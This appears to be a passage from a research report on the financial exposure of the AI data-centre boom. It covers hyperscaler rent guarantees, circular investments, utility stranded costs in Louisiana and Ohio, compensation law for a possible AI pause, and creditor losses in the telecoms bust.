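Nvidia has also reduced its planned support for SB Energy, from up to $250 billion to a $105 billion residual value guarantee, after investors questioned the risk. It cut its planned investment in SB Energy's shares from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. If funding stopped now, most of the $174 billion would presumably never be spent.

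Nscale could lose its $45 billion deal with Anthropic even if Anthropic never breached the contract. If lenders stopped lending, construction in West Virginia would probably slow, and the delay could give Anthropic the right to end the deal. Anthropic might want to do so because it has so many other commitments.

### What Google gets for guaranteeing the rent

Google can make an AI developer's lease much safer for lenders by promising to pay the rent if the tenant doesn't. Its parent, Alphabet, had signed $48.0 billion of these promises by the end of September, up from $16.9 billion nine months earlier, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). Alphabet had agreed to provide another $27.7 billion, including $10 billion for Crux AI, its computing venture with Blackstone.

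If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and, in some deals, the electricity bill. In return, it can use the building or sublet it. Under some conditions, it can instead make a termination payment to end its promise. The promises last up to 15 years, and the amount at risk shrinks as the tenant pays.

Google may also receive shares in the developer. In August 2025 it backed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to TeraWulf and received rights to buy shares that would bring its stake to about 14%. It also gains if the tenant fills the building with Google's chips, so the guarantee is partly a way to sell chips and reserve scarce space.

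Alphabet could easily afford the rent. If every tenant covered by the $48 billion defaulted at once, with an average of 12 years left on the leases, Alphabet would owe $4 billion a year, about 2% of its operating cash flow. It would also have the buildings, though it might not need them if investment had stopped across the industry.

Google's support also leaves lenders more dependent on one company. If Google backs all five developers that a fund has lent to, the fund's risk is less spread out than it may appear.

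### When a supplier owns part of its customer

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a neocloud's shares, and the neocloud spends the $10 billion on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports a profit of $7 billion and owns $10 billion of shares, but its cash has fallen by $3 billion.

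If the neocloud fails, the chipmaker writes off the shares, and its $7 billion profit becomes a $3 billion loss, equal to the cost of making the chips. A large company can afford that. But if its shareholders had valued the $7 billion as a lasting annual profit, at 25 times earnings, they would have paid $175 billion for sales the chipmaker funded itself.

SB Energy is a real example involving more companies. SoftBank controls SB Energy and is also a large shareholder in its tenant, OpenAI. To win the lease, SB Energy gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, valued at $5.5 billion. Nvidia plans to invest in SB Energy and guarantee part of the value of the project, which will presumably use Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI couldn't pay, SoftBank would lose money on both SB Energy and OpenAI. Nvidia could lose its investment and a large customer, and have to pay under the guarantee.

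Amazon and Alphabet similarly own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing. Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2025 included a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic shares. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon would have to reverse such gains while losing cloud revenue.

These deals can make sense because a supplier may understand its customer's business better than a bank does, and shares let it benefit if the customer succeeds. But according to 樊, the Federal Reserve warned in November that combining guarantees with share stakes may leave large technology companies far more exposed to a downturn than their balance-sheet debt suggests. The Fed also noted that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow has reduced their need to borrow.

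### What shareholders would lose

Shareholders could lose much more than the companies had spent. At the end of September Alphabet had $145 billion of assets not yet in service, mostly servers and data centres, and would lose that amount directly if they proved worthless. But suppose a company earns $100 billion a year and investors value it at 30 times earnings because they expect AI to make it grow. If they stopped expecting that growth and valued it at 20 times earnings, its market value would fall from $3 trillion to $2 trillion, even if its profit stayed the same and it repaid all its debts.

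Meta's operating profit fell 37% to $13.0 billion in the third quarter, even though its revenue rose 26% (Meta, 2026). Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes the fall to legal settlements as well as AI spending. Alphabet's depreciation rose from $15.1 billion to $22.0 billion in the first nine months of the year. It will rise further as the $145 billion of assets come into use, whether or not customers want them.

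If AI investment stopped, a hyperscaler's shareholders would still own a profitable advertising, shopping or software business. Shareholders in AI developers, neoclouds and project companies could lose their entire investment, because those companies have less income from other businesses.

### Would strong tenants stay?

Lenders hope that rich tenants will keep paying for space they no longer need. EconoTimes reports that Ares, Blue Owl and Blackstone point to their long leases when investors ask about AI risk. A hyperscaler with 12 years left on a lease can't leave just because demand has fallen. It could ask for a lower rent, but a landlord with a valid contract and a solvent tenant would have little reason to agree.

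The danger for landlords comes when leases end, because tenants can then leave. Suppose a hyperscaler runs 600 megawatts in its own buildings and 400 megawatts in rented ones, and its needs fall by a quarter, to 750 megawatts. If it fills its own buildings first, it needs only 150 megawatts of rented space. It would let the leases on the other 250 megawatts lapse as soon as it could, so its landlords would lose 62.5% of the rent it pays them after a 25% fall in demand.

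Meta's four-year leases at Hyperion let it decide in 2033 whether to stay, while a typical Blue Owl lease signed now lasts into the 2040s. The difference could matter to lenders well before a tenant leaves. If a building's loan falls due in 2029, a new lender can count on 13 years of rent from a lease that runs until 2042, but only four from one that ends in 2033. With only four years of rent, the lender may refuse to lend enough to repay the old loan, even if the tenant has never missed a payment.

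## What might households and taxpayers have to pay?

Households are most likely to pay through their electricity bills, because a utility can often charge all its customers for power plants that a data centre no longer needs. In Louisiana, the gas plants planned for Meta's Hyperion campus could leave the utility with more than $5 billion in costs to recover when Meta's contracts end. The US government probably wouldn't have to compensate owners if it ordered a short pause in AI computing, but the law on a long pause is unsettled. Taxpayers could also pay for a rescue, and states have already given up tax revenue to attract data centres.

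### How a power plant gets onto everyone's bill

A regulated utility has a local monopoly, and a state commission controls its prices. The commission lets the utility recover the cost of its plants and power lines over their expected lives, and earn a return on whatever it hasn't yet recovered:

yearly charge = running costs + depreciation + (allowed return × cost not yet recovered)

Suppose a gas plant costs $1 billion, should last 30 years and earns an 8% return. In the first year, customers pay $33 million of depreciation and $80 million of return, plus running costs. If the plant serves a data centre that leaves after 15 years, the utility still has $500 million to recover. Its other customers would pay $820 million over the next 15 years, including $320 million of return.

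The utility's customers would also get the plant's electricity. They may lose little or nothing if the utility would otherwise have had to build a new plant, but if it already has enough power, they would be paying for a plant they don't need.

A commission can refuse to pass imprudent spending on to customers, but it normally judges a decision by what the utility knew at the time. Customers can therefore keep paying after a bust for a plant that looked sensible during the boom. States can be stricter. In *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), the US Supreme Court let Pennsylvania keep the cost of cancelled nuclear plants off customers' bills, even though the utilities had acted prudently.

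The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) finds that regulators typically let a utility record stranded costs as an asset and seek to recover them through future bills. Some states also let the utility sell bonds that customers repay through a special charge. This lowers the interest, but customers still pay for the plant.

Utilities have a reason to accept optimistic demand forecasts. As Energy Connects' *Meta’s Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* explains, they earn their profits by building infrastructure and passing on the cost.

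### Ten gas plants for one campus

Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, wants to build ten gas plants for Hyperion. Together they would add 7.5 gigawatts of capacity and expand Louisiana's grid by more than 30%, according to Fortune (2026). State regulators approved three of the plants in August 2025 and are due to vote on the other seven on 16 December. Opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote, according to *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026). They say the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public.

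The table uses figures from S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) and two documents from opponents of the plan: Miller's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026) and Arbaje's *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks* (2026).

| | First three plants | Seven further plants |
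|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2,262 megawatts | 5,278 megawatts |
| Estimated cost | $4.4 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Meta's contract | 15 years, with three optional five-year extensions | 20 years |
| Period for recovering the cost | 30 years | 20 years for four plants, 32 for three |
| Unrecovered when the contract ends | About $2.2 billion (example) | About $3.4 billion, including batteries |

The $2.2 billion assumes that Entergy recovers the cost evenly and that the plants open when the contract starts. Arbaje calculated the $3.4 billion from Entergy's estimate that customers will have paid for about 75% of the plants and batteries after 20 years, and the figure seems reasonable. Arbaje says that about 10% of the cost of the four shorter-lived plants, or $0.7 billion, would remain. Another $2.2 billion would remain on the three others if they had 12 years left, and more if they opened after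 the contract started.

Repaying $3.4 billion over 12 years would cost customers $283 million a year. An 8% return on the unpaid balance would raise the first year's charge to $555 million. If a million households paid a third of that charge, each would pay about $185 that year, or $15 a month. Entergy told regulators in 2025 that the first three plants would raise or lower a typical household's bill by about a dollar a month.

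Disagreements over how much Meta is paying come partly from comparing different periods. *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project* (Muller, 2025) quotes Lane Sisung, the regulator's consultant, as saying that Meta covers 100% of the cost of the first three plants. *Louisiana's $3B power upgrade for Meta project raises questions* (Value the Markets) quotes a consumer advocate as saying that Meta will pay for about half. They can both be right, because Meta could pay everything due in the first 15 years and still leave half of the plants' cost to be paid later.

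Entergy says customers will want the plants anyway. Its vice president Larry Hand told regulators that if Meta left after 15 years, the plants would be "a gift paid for by Meta" that could replace older ones, according to BIZ Magazine. Sisung thought it possible but unlikely that customers would have to pay for plants Meta had abandoned.

Hand's argument is stronger for three plants than for ten. Entergy may need 2.3 gigawatts of replacement capacity in the 2040s, but it would find 7.5 gigawatts much harder to use. It could sell surplus power to neighbouring utilities, but they might have a surplus too if AI investment had stopped across the country.

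### What if Meta leaves earlier?

Meta can leave the Hyperion campus in 2033, long before either electricity contract ends. If the first three plants had then been running for four years, about $3.8 billion of their cost would remain. Laidley, the company that signed the electricity contract as the customer, would still owe minimum payments or a termination fee. But S&P Global reports that the fee doesn't cover the full cost, because Meta wouldn't agree to one that did.

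Meta owned Laidley when regulators approved the plants. Beignet, the project company that borrowed $27.3 billion for the campus, has owned it since. Miller argues that customers therefore no longer have an enforceable guarantee from Laidley's parent. This is probably an overstatement, since a guarantor usually remains bound after selling a subsidiary unless the guarantee says otherwise. The motion's point about the cap on Meta's guarantee is stronger, because the cap limits what Entergy could claim even if the guarantee is valid.

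It is also unclear whether Laidley would have to pay Entergy before Beignet's bondholders. If the bondholders came first, selling the campus might leave nothing to pay Entergy what it was owed for electricity. Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* reports that the regulators declined to investigate.

Under the proposed contract for the other seven plants, if Meta leaves early, Entergy can ask to keep the plants as "retained generators" and charge other customers for the remaining cost. Entergy would have good reason to ask, because it could continue to earn its authorised profit of about 9.7%. Arbaje argues that Entergy's shareholders should bear some of the loss instead.

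Other customers could pay more even if Meta stayed but did less computing. Meta's minimum payments exclude the fuel charge, which also covers major maintenance and space on gas pipelines. Maintenance of the seven plants comes to about $72 million a year. Meta's share of the fuel charge depends on how much electricity it uses, so if it used less, other customers would pay more of the fixed costs.

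Entergy (2026) expects its agreement with Meta to bring customers a total benefit of at least $2.65 billion. For the seven further plants, Arbaje reports that Entergy forecasts $30.4 billion of revenue and $28.5 billion of costs over 20 years, a benefit of $1.9 billion. If Meta doesn't renew, the benefit falls to $991 million, and a 3.5% rise in costs could then eliminate it.

Arbaje compares this margin with the first project, whose estimated cost rose by about 12% in May, from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) also found that one of the plants was over budget. The comparison probably overstates the danger from construction costs, because Meta's payments should rise with them during the contract. Lower electricity use is a bigger threat, and Entergy tested only the forecast Meta gave it. In August, regulators voted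 3–1 against requiring Meta to disclose more about its power demand and jobs, according to *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (McEwen, 2026).

### Minimum payments, deposits and exit fees

Many states now try to protect other customers with a large-load tariff, a set of prices and rules for very big electricity users. AEP Ohio, which delivers power to much of Ohio, has applied one to new data centres since July 2025. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets these main terms for sites of at least 25 megawatts:

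| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Contract | Up to four years to reach full power, then eight more years |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of the contracted capacity, even if the site uses less |
| Deposit or guarantee | Half of all the minimum payments, unless the customer is rich and well rated |
| Exit fee | Three years of minimum payments, available only after five years at full power |
| Cancellation or delay of over a year before connection | All of AEP Ohio's construction costs |

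A 200-megawatt campus would have to pay for at least 170 megawatts. At an assumed $10 per kilowatt a month, that is $20.4 million a year. If the campus took full power immediately, its minimum payments over eight years would be $163 million, and it would have to provide an $82 million deposit or guarantee. If it left after five years, it would owe a $61 million exit fee, equal to the minimum payments for the remaining three years.

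If the campus went bankrupt in its first year, the deposit would cover about half of its promised payments. The largest companies don't have to provide a deposit if they are rated at least A- by S&P and A3 by Moody's and have cash worth more than ten times the deposit. A hyperscaler could meet that test when it signed and be much weaker financially ten years later.

The tariff also leaves some costs uncovered. Transmission lines can last for decades, but the contract lasts no more than 12 years. The tariff doesn't protect anyone from the cost of a surplus power plant, because AEP Ohio delivers electricity and other companies generate most of it. Data centres that already had a contract are exempt for now. In August 2026, Ohio's regulator ordered data centres to give AEP Ohio notice before increasing their use, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost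 increase* (2026).

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed the Ohio settlement. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) says the companies' alternative would have put more of the cost on household bills. Manufacturers also objected, and their expert warns in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) that the tariff could itself create several billion dollars of new costs for customers.

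Tariffs like Ohio's have spread quickly. Utility Dive reports that a tracker listed 264 filings by 17 August 2026. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that the average minimum contract rose from five years in tariffs proposed before 2025 to 12 years in later ones. A failed bill in Maryland would have required contracts to last at least 20 years after the build-up period, with an exit fee worth ten years of minimum payments. Minnesota has gone further by banning utilities from putting other customers at risk of paying a data centre's stranded costs, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives.

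The amounts at stake are also growing. By October, AEP, the utility group that owns AEP Ohio, had signed up large customers with 84 gigawatts of demand (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). SB Energy's Ohio campus, which OpenAI is due to rent, accounts for 10.4 gigawatts of that, or about an eighth.

### Two nuclear projects that customers paid for

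The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, tried to build five nuclear plants in the 1970s. Eighty-eight utilities agreed to pay for plants 4 and 5 whether or not they ever produced power. After costs rose sharply and demand forecasts fell, the group cancelled both plants in January 1982, with $2.25 billion of bonds outstanding.

In June 1983, Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the legal power to agree to pay for plants they wouldn't own and might get no electricity from. The decision voided the take-or-pay contracts, and the bonds defaulted that summer. Bondholders later settled their lawsuits for about $753 million, roughly a third of the bonds' face value.

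Customers did worse on plants 1 and 3, which the group also never finished. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power across the Northwest, had backed the bonds for both plants under separate contracts that remained valid, so its customers had to keep paying for the plants.

Private companies have broader powers to sign contracts than Washington's public utilities did, so a court is unlikely to void a hyperscaler's lease for the same reason. But some AI projects involve public bodies, and lenders should check that those bodies have the authority to make long-term promises. When such a promise fails, the loss can move from customers to bondholders, or the other way round.

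Customers in South Carolina started paying for two nuclear reactors at the V.C. Summer plant during construction, because a 2007 state law let South Carolina Electric & Gas raise its prices to cover financing costs. The company and its partner, the state-owned utility Santee Cooper, had spent about $9 billion by the time they abandoned the reactors in July 2017.

Regulators later refused to let the private utility recover $1.962 billion because it had withheld important information from them. Miller cites this case in asking Louisiana's regulators to investigate Entergy. Even after the utility's new owner agreed to refunds and price cuts, South Carolina's customers had to pay more than $2 billion over 20 years. Santee Cooper had no shareholders to share the loss, so its customers had to cover most of its roughly $4 billion of nuclear debt.

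In 2025 Santee Cooper chose the investment firm Brookfield to try to finish the abandoned reactors, largely because the data-centre boom had raised demand for power. A stranded plant can become valuable again, but customers had been paying for this one for years without getting any electricity from it.

### Would the government have to pay for a halt?

If Congress passed one of the proposed pauses on AI development, contracts would determine how private companies shared the loss. A change-in-law clause sets who pays if a new law makes a project more expensive or impossible. A lease might leave the loss with the tenant by requiring rent even if the law bars the tenant from running its computers, or it might let the tenant leave, so that the landlord and its lenders bear the loss.

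The clause can make the government pay only if the government signed the contract. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks won a ruling that the government had broken its contracts with them when Congress changed the accounting rules those contracts relied on. A federal agency that promised to protect an AI project from new laws could similarly owe damages.

Other owners would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. If the government seized a campus and ran it, it would owe the owner the campus's market value, which could be much less than the campus cost, especially after investment had stopped. A ban on using the campus would be harder for the owner to challenge.

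In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the owner of Grand Central Terminal sought compensation after the city refused to let it build an office tower above the station. The Supreme Court rejected the claim after considering how much the owner had lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind its investment, and what kind of action the government had taken.

A temporary ban on training new models would probably not require compensation under this test. Most data centres could still run existing models, and an industry-wide rule meant to protect public safety looks less like a seizure. The owners' losses might also be too small. In a 1993 decision, the court pointed to earlier cases in which owners lost about 75% and more than 90% of their property's value without winning compensation. Companies that started building after Congress began debating a pause would also find it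 harder to argue that they hadn't expected one.

The government generally has to pay if a permanent rule removes all economic use of land, under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). But the court added that owners of business goods should expect that a new rule might make those goods worthless. Chips are business goods, and they make up $5.6 billion of the example campus's $8.2 billion cost. It is unsettled whether a court would consider the chips separately or whether the remaining value of the land and building would defeat the claim.

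*Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) is the most relevant case for a temporary pause. A planning agency had stopped construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote new rules. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban doesn't automatically require compensation and that courts should apply the *Penn Central* test. It also suggested that bans of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. New York's pause on permits for hyperscale data centres can last up to a year, so it doesn't exceed that threshold.

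The court reasoned partly that land recovers its value once a ban ends. That reasoning applies less well to chips. During a 32-month pause, the $5.6 billion of hardware would lose $2.5 billion of book value if depreciated over six years, or $5.0 billion if depreciated over three. The owner could argue that the ban had destroyed most of the chips' useful life. The government could reply that chips might stay useful longer in a pause because newer models would arrive more slowly. No court has decided how *Tahoe-Sierra* applies to property that loses value so quickly.

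A wartime case also favours the government. In 1942 it ordered most gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more urgent mining. The order lasted until 1945, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation. The government could use similar reasoning to defend a pause meant to prevent a serious danger from AI, though courts might give Congress less freedom in peacetime.

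Companies that lost money only because their customers had to stop would have an even weaker claim. In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel, but the government took over the steelmaker's output during the First World War. The company lost its expected profit, and the court awarded it nothing. A utility or landlord that lost income during an AI pause could face the same result.

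### Foreign investors and Germany's nuclear plants

A foreign investor may be able to bring a claim before an international tribunal under an investment treaty. These treaties often promise fair treatment and compensation for expropriation. But the tribunal in *Methanex v. United States* (2005) held that a fair, non-discriminatory rule for a public purpose normally isn't expropriation unless the government had promised the investor otherwise.

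Many investors in American data centres have no such right. The United States has no treaty with Japan that would let SoftBank, a Japanese company, bring this kind of claim, though SoftBank might be able to bring one through a subsidiary in another country. Investment treaties could matter more if a country such as Britain or Germany ordered the pause and American companies owned the data centres there, but each treaty would need checking.

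A government can end up paying compensation even when it has the right to close an industry. In 2010 Germany extended the permitted lives of its nuclear plants by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, it reversed that decision and set closing dates. The constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the closures were largely lawful, but that operators deserved compensation for some investments they had made because of the extension and for certain electricity allowances they could no longer use.

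In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion:

| Company | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

The settlement also ended a treaty claim by Vattenfall, which the Swedish government owns. The companies had waited ten years, far longer than most AI lenders could wait for repayment.

In contrast, a Dutch court rejected claims by RWE and Uniper in 2022 over a law that bans coal power from 2030. The law had given the companies about ten years to adapt. These cases suggest that a government would owe more for a sudden AI ban if it had encouraged companies to build, and less if it gave them several years' notice. Neither case binds an American court. Congress could also pay compensation even if the Constitution didn't require it.

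### Rescues and public ownership

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could guarantee some of the debt for AI infrastructure. She soon withdrew the suggestion. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI didn't want government guarantees. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies. A future government might decide differently if large employers or banks were about to fail.

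A government guarantee can cost taxpayers far more than it seemed likely to when it was granted. Suppose the government guarantees $100 billion of AI debt. If 10% of the debt defaults and lenders recover 60% of the defaulted amount, taxpayers lose $4 billion. If investment stops everywhere, so that half the debt defaults and lenders recover only 40% of it, taxpayers lose $30 billion. The guarantee would also lower borrowers' interest payments, so they might build more data centres and increase the eventual loss.

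Supporters can argue that the country needs computing power for science and defence, and that a temporary loan could prevent a wasteful fire sale. This is most convincing if a nearly finished campus has paying customers but can't refinance a loan, and much less so if nobody wants the computing. The half-built example campus wasn't worth finishing, and the government wouldn't create new customers by finishing it.

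The rescue of the American car industry in 2008 and 2009 suggests that owners can lose almost everything even when the government saves their company. The Treasury put about $80 billion into General Motors, Chrysler and their finance companies, and got back about $70 billion. General Motors' old shareholders received almost nothing. Data centres may be a different case, because car factories had customers waiting for a recovery and equipment that could last for many years.

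Governments could also buy data centres after their owners failed. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites a proposal by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier for a Canadian AI model that universities and public agencies would build and run. Switzerland has developed a language model on public computers. Buying data centres at a discount could make such projects cheaper, but the government would need to use the chips before they became obsolete. Electricity for a fully equipped 200-megawatt campus could cost $140 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

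The price would also determine how much help the old lenders got. In the earlier example, a private buyer would pay $2.54 billion for the campus. If the government paid $3.5 billion instead, the public would spend $960 million more for the same buildings and chips, with $660 million of that going to senior lenders and $300 million to junior lenders.

Households may already own some data-centre debt through their pensions. The AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* proposes keeping pension funds out of this debt.

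### Taxes that states have already given up

Louisiana exempts Meta from sales tax under a 2024 law. The state acknowledged that the law could cost "tens of millions of dollars or more each year", according to Value the Markets. The cost could be much higher, since tax at the state's 5% rate on the roughly $58 billion of chips needed to fill Hyperion would be $2.9 billion. But Louisiana wouldn't necessarily have collected that money without the exemption, because Meta might have built elsewhere.

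Meta's supporters expect up to 500 permanent jobs in return for the state's help, but Muller notes that Meta hasn't guaranteed the jobs will be permanent. If Meta left, Louisiana couldn't recover the lost tax revenue unless the agreements required Meta to repay it.

Virginia has given up more tax revenue. Its legislative auditor, JLARC, found that the state's sales-tax exemption saved data-centre companies $928 million in the 2023 financial year. Local governments there can still raise a lot of money from data centres, because many tax the computers every year. JLARC found that data centres supplied as much as 31% of one local government's revenue.

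That income could fall if companies stopped replacing their chips. A county that charged 1% a year on the book value of the example campus's $5.6 billion of hardware would collect $56 million in the first year. If the owner bought no replacements and depreciated the chips over six years, the tax would fall to $28 million after three years and to nothing after six. The county might have to raise taxes on homes or cut spending on schools, even if the data centre stayed open and its owner never missed a loan payment.

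## What happened to creditors after the telecoms overbuild?

Unsecured lenders to the telecoms companies that failed after the fibre boom lost most of their money. From 1998 to 2002, telecoms bonds traded at an average of 17.6 cents on the dollar just after default. WorldCom's bondholders eventually got about 36 cents, and Global Crossing's apparently got much less. Many AI borrowers are far richer than the telecoms companies were, but lenders to the others could lose more than telecoms lenders did, because chips lose value while their owners wait for demand to recover.

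### Too much fibre

A 1996 law opened US telecoms markets to more competition, and dozens of new carriers borrowed to build networks. The *Financial Times*, using figures from Thomson Financial, reported in 2001 that telecoms companies had raised $890 billion in syndicated loans, $415 billion in bonds and $500 billion from shareholders since 1996. Creditors therefore supplied 72% of the $1.8 trillion total. Much of the money went on takeovers and mobile licences rather than fibre.

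The plans relied on a forecast that was badly wrong. Executives at UUNET, WorldCom's internet business, said traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Commerce Department repeated the claim in 1998. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but two AT&T researchers, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, found that growth had since slowed to a doubling about once a year. Over four years, doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 25,000, compared with 16 for doubling every year.

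Digging the trench is most of the cost of laying a cable on land, so carriers laid many more fibre strands than they needed. New equipment then let each strand carry many colours of light at once, which multiplied capacity without more digging. In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that only 2.7% of installed fibre was in use. Spare strands cost little to add, so having 97% of the fibre unused doesn't mean that 97% of the money was wasted.

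Falling prices did more damage. Leasing a 150-megabit line between New York and Los Angeles for a year cost about $1.6 million in 2000 and $150,000 in 2002, a drop of more than 90%. A carrier that sold four times as much capacity at a tenth of the price would have lost 60% of its revenue, while its debts stayed the same.

### Supplier loans and capacity swaps

Equipment makers lent carriers the money to buy their products. By late 2000 Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, and its Canadian rival Nortel had promised billions more. As in today's circular deals, the supplier could report a profit on these sales, but if the carrier failed, the supplier could lose most of what it had spent making the equipment.

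In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which connected office buildings to the internet by radio. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend more, and another telecoms company, IDT, bought most of its assets for about $42.5 million. A court later ordered Lucent to return $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before the bankruptcy. It also moved Lucent's claims behind those of other creditors because Lucent had used its control over Winstar unfairly. Chipmakers that now finance their own customers could face similar legal challenges if they also control what those customers do.

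Carriers also swapped capacity. Suppose two carriers each sell the other $100 million of capacity for 20 years. Their payments cancel out. But if each counts the whole sale as revenue immediately and spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, each reports a first-year profit of $95 million. The swap also makes demand look stronger than it is, since neither carrier has found a new customer.

Swaps could make sense when each carrier needed a route the other owned. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later accused the carrier Qwest of wrongly recording more than $3.8 billion of revenue, partly from swaps. Global Crossing included swaps in the "cash revenue" it reported to investors.

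### Global Crossing: 22.7 cents for the banks

Global Crossing started in 1997 by selling undersea capacity to other carriers. When it filed for Chapter 11 in January 2002, it had a 100,000-mile network and $12.4 billion of debt, according to Accountancy Age's *Global Crossing to emerge from Chapter 11* (2002).

Global Crossing's investment stopped abruptly. Lightwave's *Global Crossing emerges from Chapter 11* (2003) puts the company's capital spending at $4.1 billion in 2000. Converge Digest, a trade publication, reports that it fell to $3.2 billion in 2001 and $89 million in 2002. The network kept running and brought in $2.9 billion of revenue in 2002 with about half as many staff.

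When Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy, two Asian companies, Hutchison Whampoa and Singapore Technologies Telemedia, offered to buy control of it. The banks and other creditors rejected the offer, but in August 2002 they accepted $250 million from the same companies, a third of the original price. CBS News' *Global Crossing Settles For Less* reports that the long auction had produced only three credible bids because the continuing collapse of the business deterred buyers.

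Hutchison later withdrew during a US national security review, so ST Telemedia bought the 61.5% stake alone and the creditors shared the rest. GlobalCapital's *Global Crossing Ticks Up With Plan Approval* gives the banks' share. The figures for other creditors are the remainder after the banks' share, with the shares valued at the price ST Telemedia paid.

| | Owed | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Bank lenders | $2.26 billion | $300 million in cash, $175 million of new notes and 6% of the shares, or about 22.7% of their claims |
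| Bondholders and other creditors | Several billion dollars | $25 million of new notes and 32.5% of the shares, worth about $157 million together |
| Shareholders | | Nothing |

ST Telemedia then bought the new notes itself, so the creditors received cash for them (Converge Digest's *Global Crossing Emerges From Chapter 11*, 2003).

Global Crossing's old bonds traded at about 9 cents on the dollar before it left bankruptcy, according to GlobalCapital's *Global Crossing Bank Holders Find Equity Value*. Buyers at that price evidently thought the new shares were worth more than ST Telemedia was paying. Global Crossing left bankruptcy in December 2003, 22 months after filing.

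The $250 million price for 61.5% of the shares implied that all the shares were worth $407 million. Adding the $200 million of notes valued the business at about $607 million. Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* cites an estimate that the network cost nearly $4 billion, which would make the valuation 15% of cost. The estimate looks low, because Global Crossing spent $7.3 billion on capital projects in 2000 and 2001 alone. The valuation was 8% of that spending, although some of the money went on Asian cables that the company no longer owned.

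Global Crossing's shareholders lost far more than its network had cost. CRN's *Global Crossing Emerging From Bankruptcy* puts investors' losses at about $50 billion. By June 2003 the old shares traded at 1.9 cents, which valued outside shareholders' stakes at $17.3 million (Global Crossing's *Form 10-K*, 2004).

### WorldCom: about 36 cents for most bondholders

WorldCom was much larger and had an investment-grade rating until May 2002. It filed for bankruptcy that July, after admitting to accounting fraud that eventually came to $11 billion. IT World Canada's *MCI emerges from bankruptcy protection* puts its debts at $32.8 billion. Total claims were probably higher, since the Taipei Times (2003) reports that the bankruptcy plan erased $35 billion and the company still emerged with $5.7 billion of debt.

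WorldCom had bought other carriers, including MCI and Intermedia, that had borrowed in their own names. Lenders to those companies had a more direct claim on their assets than lenders to the parent did. WorldCom's *Form T-3* (2003) estimated what each group would receive:

| Creditors | Estimated recovery, May 2003 |
|---|---|
| Most secured lenders | 100% |
| Intermedia's senior bondholders | 93.5% |
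| MCI's senior bondholders | 80% |
| Intermedia's junior bondholders | 46.4% |
| WorldCom's senior bondholders | 35.9% |
| WorldCom's suppliers and other general creditors | 35.9% |
| MCI's junior bondholders | Nothing |
| Shareholders | Nothing |

WorldCom's reorganization plan combined the debts and assets of most of its companies, and lenders to MCI and Intermedia recovered more as part of a settlement over that combination. Secured lenders did well, but WorldCom had few because its credit rating had made investors willing to lend without collateral.

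Some creditors gained by holding out. InternetNews' *MCI in Deal with Dissident Creditors* reports that MCI's junior bondholders, who were owed about $750 million, negotiated a recovery of roughly 45 cents on the dollar.

Most WorldCom bondholders received 35.7 cents on the dollar in new shares and bonds, according to *MCI emerges from Chapter 11*. The company, renamed MCI, also paid the SEC $750 million for investors who had lost money through its fraud. Investors later recovered more than $6 billion in lawsuits, mostly from banks that had sold WorldCom's bonds. The SEC and lawsuit payments depended on claims of wrongdoing, so lenders to an honest company that built too much couldn't count on similar payments.

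Verizon bought MCI in January 2006 for about $8.5 billion, or 8% of the $104 billion of assets WorldCom had listed in its bankruptcy filing. The comparison overstates the loss on the network, because much of the $104 billion was goodwill, the amount WorldCom had paid for other companies above the value of their assets.

### Losses across the industry

Altman and Bana tracked American and Canadian junk bonds in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* (2003). The last column gives the average price of telecoms bonds just after default, weighted by bond size.

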